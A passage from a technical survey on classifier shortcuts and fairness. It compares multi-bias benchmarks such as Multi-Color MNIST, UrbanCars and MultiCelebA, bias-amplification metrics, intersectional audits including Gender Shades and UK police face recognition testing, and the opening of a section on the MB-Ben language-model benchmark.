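| Network | Watermark's effect on the margin | Accuracy when only the watermark conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.6 → 3.3 | 97.3% → 93.5% |
| CLIP, all layers trained | 2.6 → 4.0 | 98.4% → 94.8% |
| CLIP, last layer trained | 5.6 → 4.9 | 96.2% → 89.5% |

In the last row, the watermark's effect shrank while the error rate rose from 3.8% to 10.5%. Loss of support predicts this, and heavier reliance would not explain it. In the other two rows, the effect grew, so both explanations may apply.

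But the scale of a network's scores can differ between training runs, so one clue's effect may increase only because the scale did. When the ResNet-50's training covered the watermark, the background's effect rose by 14%, from 4.4 to 5.0, and the bird's effect rose by 20%, from 9.3 to 11.2. The network did not rely on the background any more than before relative to the bird, yet its accuracy with a conflicting background fell from 91.9% to 86.2%.

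A repeat of the UrbanCars experiment supports the same conclusion. JTT widened the object gap from 10.1 to 16.4 points, which Alavi describes as amplifying the object shortcut. But swapping the object changed 13.7% of JTT's answers and 18.0% of ERM's. Counting changed answers is a cruder test than measuring the margin, because a swap can change the margin a lot without changing the answer. Even so, JTT's lower percentage is hard to reconcile with heavier reliance on the object.

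One of the five cat-and-dog networks with four shortcuts came to rely more heavily on the striped pattern after training covered the other three shortcuts. Randomly changing the pattern moved this network's margin by an average of only 0.08 after ordinary training, but by 2.97 after the training that covered the other three. Testing the network only before this correction would have missed its reliance on the pattern.

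## What benchmarks with several biases measure that single-bias ones miss

A classifier can stop using one shortcut and still depend on another, which a test with a single bias would not reveal. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (Li, Hoogs and Xu, 2022) introduced Multi-Color MNIST to detect such cases. Its images are handwritten digits on a background with one colour on the left and another on the right, and in the training set both colours usually match the digit. A classifier trained with Learning from Failure was about 52% accurate whether or not the left colour matched the digit, so it seemed to have no left-colour bias. But it was 99% accurate when the right colour matched and 5% accurate when it did not.

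### Six benchmarks compared

The table compares Multi-Color MNIST with five other tests. In *BAdd*, Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) introduced FB-Biased-MNIST, where the biases are the colours of the digit (the foreground) and the background. They also trained classifiers to predict gender on all of CelebA, with lipstick and heavy make-up as biases, as Li, Hoogs and Xu had done. In *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025) built a test from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with labelled objects, and inferred people's gender from words in the captions.

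| Benchmark | Target | Biases | Share aligned in training | Images | Fully conflicting training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Color MNIST | digit | left colour, right colour | 99%, 95% | synthetic | about 30 (0.05%) |
| FB-Biased-MNIST | digit | digit colour, background colour | 90%, 95% or 99% each | synthetic | about 600, 150 or 6 (1%, 0.25% or 0.01%) |
| UrbanCars | urban or country car | background, nearby object | 95% each | synthetic, from real photographs | 20 (0.25%) |
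| MultiCelebA | high or low cheekbones | gender, age | 95.3% each | real, specially selected | 150 (0.22%) |
| CelebA gender | gender | lipstick, heavy make-up | women: 80.6%, 66.3%; men: 99.4%, 99.7% | real | at most 19.4% of women and 0.3% of men |
| COCO split | gender | sports or outdoor objects, kitchen or indoor objects | not reported | real | not reported |

The sizes for the two MNIST sets assume 60,000 training images and colours that are independent for each digit. For CelebA gender, the limits follow from the shares of women without lipstick and of men with heavy make-up. Women with neither lipstick nor heavy make-up and men with both all conflict with both biases, but such women are common in the training data and such men are rare.

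### The two MNIST sets

In Multi-Color MNIST, the left colour predicts the digit more reliably than the right, to reflect how real biases differ in strength. For each colour, the test set contains equal numbers of aligned and conflicting images. The table shows results for three classifiers, with the left colour as the first bias. The gap for a colour is the mean accuracy of the two cells where that colour matches the digit, minus the mean accuracy of the two cells where it does not.

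| Classifier | GG | GC | CG | CC | Unbiased accuracy | Left gap | Right gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, Kim and colleagues | 100.0% | 96.5% | 79.5% | 20.8% | 74.2% | 48.1 | 31.1 |
| ERM, Li, Hoogs and Xu | 100.0% | 97.1% | 27.5% | 5.2% | 57.4% | 82.2 | 12.6 |
| Learning from Failure | 99.6% | 4.7% | 98.6% | 5.1% | 52.0% | 0.3 | 94.2 |

With ten digits, guessing scores 10%, so 20.8% on the fully conflicting group is still better than guessing, unlike the 19.0% on MultiCelebA.

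The two ERM rows differ by far more than chance can explain, since each cell has about 2,500 test images. Errors compound in both, but the difference affects comparisons between methods. Kim and colleagues copied the results for four other methods from the earlier paper and listed them alongside their own ERM result. One of these methods, DebiAN, has an unbiased accuracy of 72.0%, which is 15 points above ERM in the earlier paper, where DebiAN was introduced, and 2 points below ERM in the later one.

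The result for Learning from Failure also depends on the benchmark's setup. When Li, Hoogs and Xu made both colours 95% reliable, the method's accuracy on the fully conflicting group rose from 5.1% to 39.6%, though it varied a lot between training runs.

FB-Biased-MNIST comes with a single accuracy figure, not broken down by which colours match the digit. In its test set, each of the two colours matches the digit 10% of the time, as expected by chance with ten colours. If the two colours are independent, both conflict with the digit in 81% of test images, one does in 18%, and neither does in 1%. The overall accuracy therefore mostly reflects accuracy on images where both colours conflict.

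ERM scored 82.5%, 57.9% and 25.5% as the strength of the biases rose from 90% to 95% and 99%. Its accuracy on the fully conflicting group was therefore at least 78%, 48% and 8%, the values it would have if it classified every other image correctly. This kind of test is much harsher than an average over four equal cells. The ERM classifier that scored 74.2% on Multi-Color MNIST would score 34% with this test's mix of images.

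### Good scores on one bias do not carry over

Several methods that do well on the standard blond-hair test, where gender is the only bias, do badly on MultiCelebA. The figures below come from Kim and colleagues' comparison. Upweighting gives examples from rarer groups more weight in the loss.

| Method | Blond hair, worst group | MultiCelebA, CC |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 47.8% | 19.0% |
| Learning from Failure | 70.6% | 71.5% |
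| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 80.7% | 28.5% |
| Just Train Twice (JTT) | 81.5% | 51.9% |
| Upweighting | 83.3% | 78.7% |
| Subsampling | 85.6% | 78.0% |
| GroupDRO | 88.9% | 74.6% |

JTT falls by 30 points and last-layer retraining by 52. The tests differ in their targets and network sizes as well as in the number of biases. But the best method in the comparison falls only from 89.8% to 82.6%, so a harder task explains just a small part of the other two declines. The MultiCelebA figures average the two halves of CC, so accuracy on the worse half may be even lower.

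The ranking of methods also changes. JTT beats Learning from Failure by 11 points when gender is the only bias but loses to it by 20 points on MultiCelebA, where simple upweighting also moves ahead of GroupDRO. Someone choosing a method from the blond-hair results could easily pick a poor one for data with two strong biases.

This version of last-layer retraining took its balanced data from the training set, which allows at most 40 images per group. Lack of data is probably not the main problem, because subsampling trains the whole network on a similarly small balanced set and reaches 78.0%. Kim and colleagues suggest that the ERM network's features are inadequate when there are several biases. If those features contain little information about cheekbones, a new final layer cannot recover it.

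### Scoring one bias at a time

On Multi-Color MNIST, UrbanCars and MultiCelebA, researchers report accuracy separately for images that conflict with both biases, but on CelebA gender prediction and the COCO split they score each bias on its own, regardless of whether the image also conflicts with the other.

Sarridis and colleagues report that an ordinary gender classifier was 91.1% accurate on images that conflict on lipstick and 86.7% accurate on those that conflict on make-up. We can't tell from these figures whether errors compound. Suppose that half the images in each conflicting set also conflict on the other attribute, and that accuracy is 90% on both sets. The classifier could be 90% accurate in each of GC, CG and CC, so that its errors don't compound, or 100% accurate in GC and CG but 80% accurate in CC, so that they do. The COCO results, where ERM was 64.6% accurate on conflicts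 with sports objects and 67.4% on conflicts with kitchen objects, have the same limitation.

Average accuracy over all images that conflict on lipstick can also be high even when accuracy on the men is very poor. About 19% of the women in CelebA wear no lipstick and 0.6% of the men wear it, so men make up only about 2% of these images. Li, Hoogs and Xu instead measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and lipstick, where their ordinary classifier scored only 53.9%. If the 91.1% is a simple average over images, the two classifiers may behave quite similarly.

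### What accuracy measures hide

Worst-group accuracy does not show which bias caused the errors. On Multi-Color MNIST, the ERM classifier of Li, Hoogs and Xu relied mainly on the left colour and Learning from Failure almost entirely on the right colour, yet their worst-group accuracies were similar, at 5.2% and 4.7%. The accuracy gaps for each bias show this difference, which anyone who wants to correct the classifier needs to know.

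Gaps can be misleading when researchers measure them from in-distribution accuracy, as they usually do for UrbanCars, because a classifier that gets worse at everything can have a small gap. In Kim and colleagues' results, subsampling had a gap of 6.3 points on the fully conflicting group, compared with 16.4 for GroupDRO. But subsampling was only 64.8% accurate on that group, while GroupDRO was 75.2% accurate. Subsampling's gap was small because its in-distribution accuracy was only 71.1%.

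With k biases, the fully conflicting group is one of 2^k groups, so it counts for less in unbiased accuracy as the number of biases grows. A classifier that is wrong on every fully conflicting example and right on all others has an unbiased accuracy of 50% with one bias, 75% with two and 87.5% with three.

The mean can also hide a trade-off between cells. On MultiCelebA, JTT raised accuracy in CC from 19.0% to 51.9% but lowered it in GC from 89.2% to 60.8% and in GG from 98.2% to 76.1%. The mean of the four cells changed little, from 66.2% for ERM to 63.5% for JTT. Kim and colleagues report unbiased accuracies of 63.8% and 64.7%, which do not match their cell figures. They recommend looking first at unbiased accuracy, then at CC, and then checking that the other cells are also reasonably high.

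### Measuring whether a model exaggerates its training data

*Men Also Do Laundry* (Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, 2023) measures how much a model's predictions exaggerate an association in its training data, which is called *bias amplification*. The models predict a person's gender together with attributes of the scene, such as the objects in it.

Combinations of attributes can be informative in ways that single ones are not. In imSitu, a dataset of photographed activities, pictures of people unloading things show more men than women, and so do pictures taken indoors. But pictures of people unloading things indoors show more women, often with laundry or dishes. To capture such patterns, *multi-attribute bias amplification* covers every combination of attributes m that occurs in the data:

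1. Among the training images with m, find the share that show gender g: b_train(m, g) = n(m, g) / Σ n(m, g′), where n counts images and the sum runs over all genders g′ in the labels.
2. Find the same share, b_pred(m, g), in the model's predictions for the test images.
3. Set Δ(m, g) = b_pred(m, g) − b_train(m, g) if b_train(m, g) is greater than 1/G, where G is the number of genders in the labels. Otherwise set it to 0.
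4. Average the absolute values: (100/M) Σ |Δ(m, g)|, where M is the number of combinations.

Zhao and colleagues also report the variance of Δ, which shows whether a few combinations cause most of the amplification. Taking absolute values stops increases and decreases from cancelling. In one of their tests, two nearly equal shifts in opposite directions scored about zero on an older measure.

One demonstration of the measure used handwritten digits with white pixels in up to three corners. Half of the digits belonged to one category and half to another, and the model had to predict the category and the white corners. Each corner on its own was equally common in both categories, but combinations were not. For example, 80% of the training images with white pixels at the top left and bottom left belonged to one category, and in the model's predictions this share rose to 92%. The new measure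 gave 9.2, whereas older measures, which consider one attribute at a time, gave 0.0.

For their tests on real photographs, Zhao and colleagues first balanced the training data so that each single attribute was about equally common in every category. The average absolute shift was larger for all combinations of attributes than for single attributes on COCO (21.9 versus 5.5) and imSitu (9.4 versus 1.3). On CelebA, where the categories were hair colours, it was slightly larger for single attributes (27.4 versus 23.1). Balancing single attributes is therefore not enough to prevent amplification, though combinations do not always show more of it.

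They also found that a correction can reduce amplification for single attributes but increase it for combinations. On COCO, a resampling method called data repair cut the size of the single-attribute score from 0.6 to 0.3, while the multi-attribute score rose from 14.5 to 17.2. Data repair also discards training images and made the model less accurate overall, so this result is weaker evidence of a Whac-A-Mole effect than it seems. On imSitu, however, the same method lowered the multi-attribute score from 37.5 to 16.2.

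### Scaled Bias Amplification

Dwivedi and colleagues criticise this measure for counting rare combinations as much as common ones. They also object that it compares predictions on the test set with labels in the training set, so a difference between the two sets looks like amplification.

On FB-Biased-MNIST, the mismatch between training and test data can make the multi-attribute score misleading. At a bias strength of 99%, BAdd, a method that uses bias labels in training, was 69.5% accurate and ERM only 25.5%, but BAdd had a higher (worse) score, 22.8 compared with 14.5. A classifier that ignores colour should link each colour to its usual digit in about 10% of these test images, compared with 99% in training. The formula takes absolute values, so this large decrease counts as amplification.

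Their alternative, *Scaled Bias Amplification* (SBA), uses only the test set. For each attribute m and gender g (or other target class), Δ(g, m) is the share of g among images with m according to the model's predictions, minus the true share. The score is

SBA = (1 / (G × M)) Σ w(m) × |Δ(g, m)|, with w(m) = 1 / √(n(m) + ε),

where G and M are now the numbers of classes and attributes, n(m) is the number of test images with attribute m, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. On FB-Biased-MNIST at 99%, SBA is 1.07 for ERM and 0.32 for BAdd, which agrees with their accuracies. (The formula itself cannot exceed 1 for attributes that occur in the test set, so the published scores must include a constant factor.)

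Dwivedi and colleagues want to keep noisy estimates for rare attributes from dominating the score, but w(m) gives rare attributes more weight. An attribute with 50 test images gets ten times the weight of one with 5,000, although its estimate is about ten times as noisy. The weights also make the score depend on the size of the test set. Four times as many images of the same kind would halve the score, so SBA scores from different datasets are not comparable.

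### When accuracy and amplification disagree

On CelebA gender prediction, Dwivedi and colleagues found that BAdd was more accurate than ERM on images where lipstick goes against its usual correlation with gender (93.0% versus 89.1%) and on images where make-up does (91.0% versus 84.7%). But BAdd had worse bias amplification than ERM, both on SBA (1.39 versus 0.37) and on multi-attribute bias amplification (0.90 versus 0.74).

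These results are compatible because amplification depends only on how many people the model assigns to each gender, and mistakes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose that 1,000 test images show heavy make-up, 990 of women and 10 of men, and compare two classifiers:

| | Men classified as women | Women classified as men | Mean accuracy over the two genders | Predicted share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
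| Classifier A | 5 | 5 | 74.7% | 99.0% |
| Classifier B | 0 | 20 | 99.0% | 97.0% |

Classifier A gets half of the men wrong, but its predicted share of women is exactly right, so it has no amplification. Classifier B gets every man right and has much higher unbiased accuracy, but its predicted share of women is off by two points. BAdd may involve a similar tradeoff, but the published scores aren't detailed enough to confirm it. Accuracy in each cell is a more direct measure of whether a classifier fails people with several conflicting attributes. Amplification is more useful when the overall proportions matter, such as when someone uses a model to count the women in a collection of photographs.

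### How much a small cell can tell

Suppose a cell has 50 test images and a classifier gets 10 of them right. The measured accuracy is 20%, with a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 33%. Near 50% accuracy, the margin is about ±14 points, and reducing it to ±3 points would take more than 1,000 images.

The CelebA test set for gender prediction includes about 7,700 men, of whom roughly 45 wear lipstick and 25 wear heavy make-up. In the experiments by Li, Hoogs and Xu, DebiAN raised accuracy on the worst-performing group for lipstick from 53.9% to 61.7%. If that group is men with lipstick, DebiAN classified only three or four more men correctly.

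Repeating the training does not remove this uncertainty. Papers usually give the standard deviation over several training runs, but all the runs use the same test images, so the standard deviation does not include the error from having so few of them. Comparing two methods on the same images helps somewhat, because only the images on which they disagree affect the difference between their scores.

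Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low when there are many groups, because it is the lowest of several noisy figures. If eight groups each have 50 test images and a true accuracy of 80%, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 72% on average. With sixteen such groups, it will be about 70%. Adding a bias can therefore lower the measured worst-group accuracy even if the classifier does not use the new attribute.

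Synthetic benchmarks avoid most of this problem because their makers can generate as many test images as they need for every cell. Benchmarks built from real photographs quickly run short of images. Kim and colleagues found that adding biases leaves some cells empty, and that only a handful of CelebA's 40 attributes are suitable.

### Checking that the classifier uses the attribute

An attribute can be correlated with the target without becoming a shortcut. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) examined six attributes that are unevenly distributed between blond and non-blond people in CelebA. For each attribute, it measured an ordinary hair-colour classifier's accuracy on the combination of hair colour and attribute that is rarest in the training set.

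| Attribute | Accuracy on the rarest combination |
|---|---|
| Beard | 42.3% |
| Male | 48.5% |
| Heavy make-up | 79.0% |
| Lipstick | 79.1% |
| Pale skin | 87.1% |
| Young | 88.2% |

The figures for age and pale skin are close to the average accuracy of just under 90%, so the classifier seems to make little use of either. A hair-colour benchmark with gender and age as its two biases would have eight groups, but it would mostly measure reliance on gender.

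Sarridis and colleagues used a similar comparison to choose which biases to include. Their gender classifier was 98.5% accurate on images where smiling conflicted with gender, so it hardly relied on smiling. They kept lipstick and make-up because these had the largest effects. The comparison can rule out attributes, but low accuracy does not prove that a classifier uses one. For example, accuracy was lower (94.5%) when glasses conflicted with gender, but glasses cover part of the face, which could make those people harder for any method to classify.

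A classifier's errors on two labelled attributes may also come from a single shortcut. Nearly everyone with a beard is a man, so a classifier that responds only to gender would do badly both on blond men and on blond people with beards. Comparing bearded and beardless blond men would help to separate the two effects, but the published figures for one bias at a time do not allow that comparison. The same problem applies to lipstick and make-up.

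Editing only one attribute in an image would show more directly whether a classifier uses it, but this is easier with a watermark than with a person's age. For MultiCelebA, Kim and colleagues did not require the check they used for gender and age when they included open mouths and smiling. The main evidence that the classifier uses open mouths and smiling is therefore its lower accuracy when these two attributes conflict.

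## How conflicting biases differ from errors on intersecting demographic groups

The MultiCelebA classifier does worst on old men with high cheekbones and young women with low ones, but young women with high cheekbones are among the people it classifies best. Its errors therefore don't depend on age and gender alone. This differs from the well-known finding that commercial software often mistakes darker-skinned women for men, which concerns a demographic group as a whole.

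Errors from *conflicting biases* depend on how a person's attributes relate to the correct answer. An *intersectional disparity* is a difference in error rates between groups defined only by a combination of demographic attributes, such as darker-skinned women, regardless of each person's correct answer. The blond-hair task, which involves a single attribute, shows how a conflict can cause errors without putting the whole demographic group at a disadvantage. ERM misclassified more than half of the blond men, but its accuracy, weighted by the make-up of the training set, was 98% for men and 94% for women. Conversely, a smile detector trained on very few pictures of older Black women might miss their smiles and also detect smiles that aren't there, even if smiling were equally common in every group and no demographic attribute predicted it.

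The two problems also need different remedies. More pictures of older Black women would probably help the smile detector, but adding pictures of men would do little to reduce errors on blond men if nearly all of the new pictures showed men with dark hair.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known study of an intersectional disparity. In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labelled faces as male or female. Existing face datasets contained few darker-skinned women, so they collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the study counted the upper three types as darker. The table gives the share of each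 group that each service misclassified.

| Group | People (approx.) | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Gender is the target here, so skin type is the only attribute that could act as a bias. The four groups have the same structure as those in the blond-hair test. If a service treated darker skin as a sign of being male, darker skin would increase errors on women and reduce them on men. Face++ fits this pattern fairly well, since its error rate on men was already too low to fall much. The other two services made more errors on darker-skinned people of both genders, so something else must have made these faces harder for them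 to classify.

The companies did not disclose their training data. In IJB-A, a public face dataset that Buolamwini and Gebru examined, men make up 78% of the darker-skinned people and 75% of the lighter-skinned people. Because the two proportions are similar, a classifier trained on data like these would be unlikely to learn skin type as a shortcut for gender, but it would have few examples of darker-skinned women.

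All three companies soon released new versions. When researchers repeated the test in August 2018, the gap between the best and worst groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate on all three. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, did much worse on this group, with error rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) tested Amazon, Microsoft and an open-source classifier on another collection of photographs, and all three were least accurate on African-American women.

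### IBM's errors and the log-odds rule

The log-odds rule predicted errors from two conflicting biases fairly well, but it greatly overestimates IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women. Compared with lighter-skinned men, the odds of an error were about 25 times higher for lighter-skinned women and 45 times higher for darker-skinned men. Multiplying both factors by the odds for lighter-skinned men predicts an error rate of 78% for darker-skinned women, but the actual rate was 34.7%. That is still more than the sum of the separate effects, since adding both groups' excess errors to the rate for lighter-skinned men would give 18.8%.

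The prediction is unreliable because IBM's service misclassified only about one lighter-skinned man. Two such errors would lower the prediction to 67%, and seven would lower it to 36%, close to the actual rate. For Face++, the rule instead underestimates the rate, predicting about 5% when the actual rate was 34.5%.

There is no strong reason to expect the rule to work here, because it describes clues that each push the score towards the wrong class, and "female" is the right class for these women. Errors can therefore compound on a demographic intersection for reasons unrelated to conflicting shortcuts, and the four error rates alone are not enough to identify the cause.

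### Possible causes

One possible cause is a lack of training images. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, Microsoft greatly improved its results on Black women by balancing its datasets. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because adding pictures of darker-skinned women can also add women with short hair or no make-up, which weakens any shortcut based on hair length or make-up.

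Image quality is another possible explanation, since camera settings are often tuned to lighter skin. To check the effect of differences between the parliaments' photographs, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were consistent and high-resolution. Error rates for darker-skinned women still ranged from 23.8% to 36.0%, while no service misclassified any of the lighter-skinned women. But there were only about 27 lighter-skinned women, and the same camera settings can still expose darker faces less well.

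An analysis by Muthukumar, cited in *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020), concluded that skin type had a minimal effect on gender classifiers' decisions. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) therefore examines other features, including hair.

A shortcut based on hair could produce a large disparity between skin types without using skin. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 50% of women with short hair and 2% of women with long hair, whatever their skin type. If 60% of the darker-skinned women in a test have short hair and only 8% of the lighter-skinned women do, the error rates will be 30.8% for darker-skinned women and 5.8% for lighter-skinned women. A conflicting bias would cause this entire intersectional disparity, which would disappear if the comparison included only women with short hair.

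Experiments could separate the three causes by changing one thing at a time.

| Suspected cause | Experiment | Result if the cause is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Few training images | Train copies of one network on different numbers of darker-skinned women, with the same mix of hairstyles and make-up each time | Errors on darker-skinned women fall as their number grows |
| Image quality | Photograph the same people at several exposures | The gap narrows when every face is well exposed |
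| Hair or make-up as a shortcut | Change only the hair or make-up in each picture | The predicted gender often changes, for lighter-skinned women too |

The causes may also act together. Poor lighting or a lack of training images reduces the core feature's contribution to the margin, and short hair that would not change the classifier's answer for a clear face may then be enough to change it. An experiment should therefore also test these changes in combination.

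### What recent tests show

The most detailed recent evidence comes from face recognition, which compares two photographs to determine whether they show the same person. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (October 2025) reports on the software British police use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. The laboratory recruited 401 people and ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in a test database of about 180,000 images. Each of the six groups below supplied about 30,000 of these images. Any match above a chosen similarity threshold was a false positive. At a threshold of 0.8, the following shares of searches produced a false positive.

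| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Black | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| White | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The averages for each attribute, such as 5.5% for Black people and 3.8% for women, don't show how unusual the rate for Black women is. Black men had almost as few false positives as white people. The figure for Black women is uncertain, with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, but the difference from Black men is statistically significant. At a threshold of 0.75, where every group had some errors, the rate for Black women was 38.5%, compared with the roughly 12% that the log-odds rule predicts from the rates for Black men and white people.

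Black women did not have the highest rate of every kind of error. In searches for people who were in the database, at a threshold of 0.9, the software found 90.1% of Black women and 83.0% of Black men. *FRTE Demographics*, a page by the US standards institute NIST, attributes missed matches and false positives to different causes. Missed matches depend strongly on image quality. False positives also occur with good images, when an algorithm gives generally higher similarity scores to pairs of different people from one group. This can happen if the training data contain too few people from that group.

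The Federation of American Scientists reports that, in NIST's tests, the best-performing system in March 2025 had 358 times as many false positives for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Averaged over the top ten systems, the false positive rate was 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for those aged 20 to 35. When errors are rare, adding effects in log-odds is nearly the same as multiplying error-rate ratios, and these three ratios multiply to about 307. That is close to 358, although the ratios are averages over ten systems and use a different age comparison. Estimates for such narrow groups are also noisy. According to the report, the chief scientist of a leading company said that, in practice, the difference between racial groups is a factor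 of about 1.5.

Results are less uniform in tests of face analysis. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) introduced FHIBE, a set of 10,318 images of 1,981 people who consented to this use and reported their own demographic details. A post about the project, *FHIBE*, reports that models tended to do better on younger and lighter-skinned people, but that results varied by model and task. It also reports that CLIP got some people's gender wrong because of their hairstyle, an error caused by a conflicting attribute.

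*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three gender classifiers on artificial faces and may have found both kinds of error. On faces generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1, one classifier, InsightFace, recognised 84.8% of "happy" women as female but only 28.5% of "unhappy" ones. It may have treated an unsmiling face as a sign of being male, though the generator may also have drawn unhappy women with more masculine features. InsightFace and a second classifier, DeepFace, were least accurate on Black women. The third, FairFace, was at least 95.5% accurate on women of every racial group, so a large disparity is avoidable, at least on these images.

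### Fair on each attribute, unfair on the combination

Gender Shades found differences by gender and by skin type even before combining them. In other cases, checking one attribute at a time reveals nothing at all. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a classifier that approves only Black men and white women. With 100 people in each group, the numbers approved are:

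| | Men | Women | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| White | 0 | 100 | 50% |
| Approval rate | 50% | 50% | |

A classifier can treat men and women equally, and Black and white people equally, yet reject every Black woman and every white man. This is called *fairness gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

Two conflicting biases can produce a milder version of this pattern. Suppose half of the people in each demographic group have high cheekbones, and the MultiCelebA classifier is equally accurate on the two demographic groups in each cell. Young women and old men are then each split evenly between GG (98.2% accuracy) and CC (19.0%), so accuracy for each group averages 58.6%. Young men and old women are each split evenly between GC (89.2%) and CG (58.2%), which averages 73.7%.

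| | Women | Men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 58.6% | 73.7% | 66.2% |
| Old | 73.7% | 58.6% | 66.2% |
| Average | 66.2% | 66.2% | |

An audit by gender alone or age alone would find no difference, but an audit of the combinations would find a gap of 15 points. This gap comes entirely from compounding, because all four groups would have the same average if the excess errors only added. The audit of combinations would still miss the much larger difference between 98.2% and 19.0%, which appears only when the auditor also separates people by the correct answer.

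*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarises later experiments in which common methods for making classifiers fair often equalised results for each attribute but left substantial differences between combinations of attributes.

Checking every combination becomes impractical, since 18 yes-or-no attributes define 262,144 groups. Kearns and colleagues point out that the sample needed to estimate one average per group to a given precision grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, so the amount of data is not the main obstacle for their purposes. However, these averages are taken over the whole population, so a very small group hardly affects them even if the classifier is wrong about everyone in it. Measuring the error rate within each group requires enough people from that group. FHIBE has 1,234 groups defined by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone,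 and half of them have nine images or fewer, too few for a reliable error rate.

The other obstacle is computation. Finding the worst-treated group amounts to learning a rule that predicts the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes. If a rule such as "Black and female" predicts rejection better than chance, it describes a group that the classifier rejects unusually often. Kearns and colleagues prove that even when the rules are simple combinations of attributes, this search is as hard as a standard problem in learning theory for which no fast method is likely to succeed in every case. Ordinary methods such as logistic regression often work in practice, but they can miss such a group.

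The auditor also has to limit which groups to consider, because every imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of exactly those people it misclassified, who may have nothing else in common.

### Harm in actual use

Benchmarks with several biases show how a classifier can fail, but they contain no evidence about harm. A program's failure to recognise someone's high cheekbones has no obvious consequence for that person, and the researchers chose the correlations in the training data. Gender classification is closer to real use, since companies have sold it to software developers as a ready-made service. Xiang and colleagues note that wrong guesses about attributes such as gender can cause psychological harm, but the best-documented harms come from face recognition.

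The Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States linked to mistaken face recognition by March 2026, mostly of Black people. Christopher Gatlin, one of those arrested, spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit. The software matched him to a grainy picture of a partly hidden face, and the police then steered the victim towards identifying him. Between 2012 and 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, mainly in non-white neighbourhoods. Its staff, who had little training, confronted and searched innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl. In both cases the harm depended on poor images and how people acted on the results, as well as on the software's errors, and neither case shows that a conflicting shortcut caused the mistake.

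Who is most at risk of a false match also depends on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory calculated who would appear as the top false match at a threshold of 0.7. If police searched equally often for people from all six groups, 37% of these matches would be Black women and 4% white men. If searches followed arrest numbers, 9% would be Black women and 29% white men. Black women would still be heavily over-represented, because they account for about 1% of those arrests, while white men, at 69% of arrests, would be under-represented.

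A higher threshold reduces false positives for everyone, and the laboratory found none at 0.9, but it also returns fewer candidates. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, forces complained that a more accurate version of the system gave them fewer potential suspects, then successfully argued to keep using a version known to be biased. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias until the previous week.

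The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm that it says has "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. This is less reassuring if the test was small. With the old software at a threshold of 0.85, 1.2% of searches for Black women gave a false positive, compared with none of the searches for white people. Even with 401 volunteers, the laboratory considered the differences too small to be assessed as statistically significant.

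## Whether language models are misled by several simple biases at once

In text, a spurious attribute can be as simple as sentence length. Sun, Kan and colleagues introduced the MB-Ben benchmark in *Benchmarking and Pushing the Multi-Bias Elimination Boundary of LLMs* (2025) and updated it in 2026. It tests language models on items with several such attributes. Accuracy drops sharply when the number of misleading cues rises from three to five, but a single disputed cue could account for the whole drop.

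### A test with up to five misleading cues

In each item, the model reads two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis. It must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The 2025 version has 12,000 items, a third for each answer, and every item contains five cues that make models more likely to answer "entailment":

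- The hypothesis is more than five words shorter than the premise.
- More than 80% of the words overlap.
- An automatic measure rates the two texts as very similar in meaning.
- One of them contains a speculative word, such as "might".
- The premise gives a person a mostly male occupation, and the hypothesis uses "he".

The items whose correct answer is "entailment" are therefore aligned with all five biases, and the other two thirds conflict with all five.

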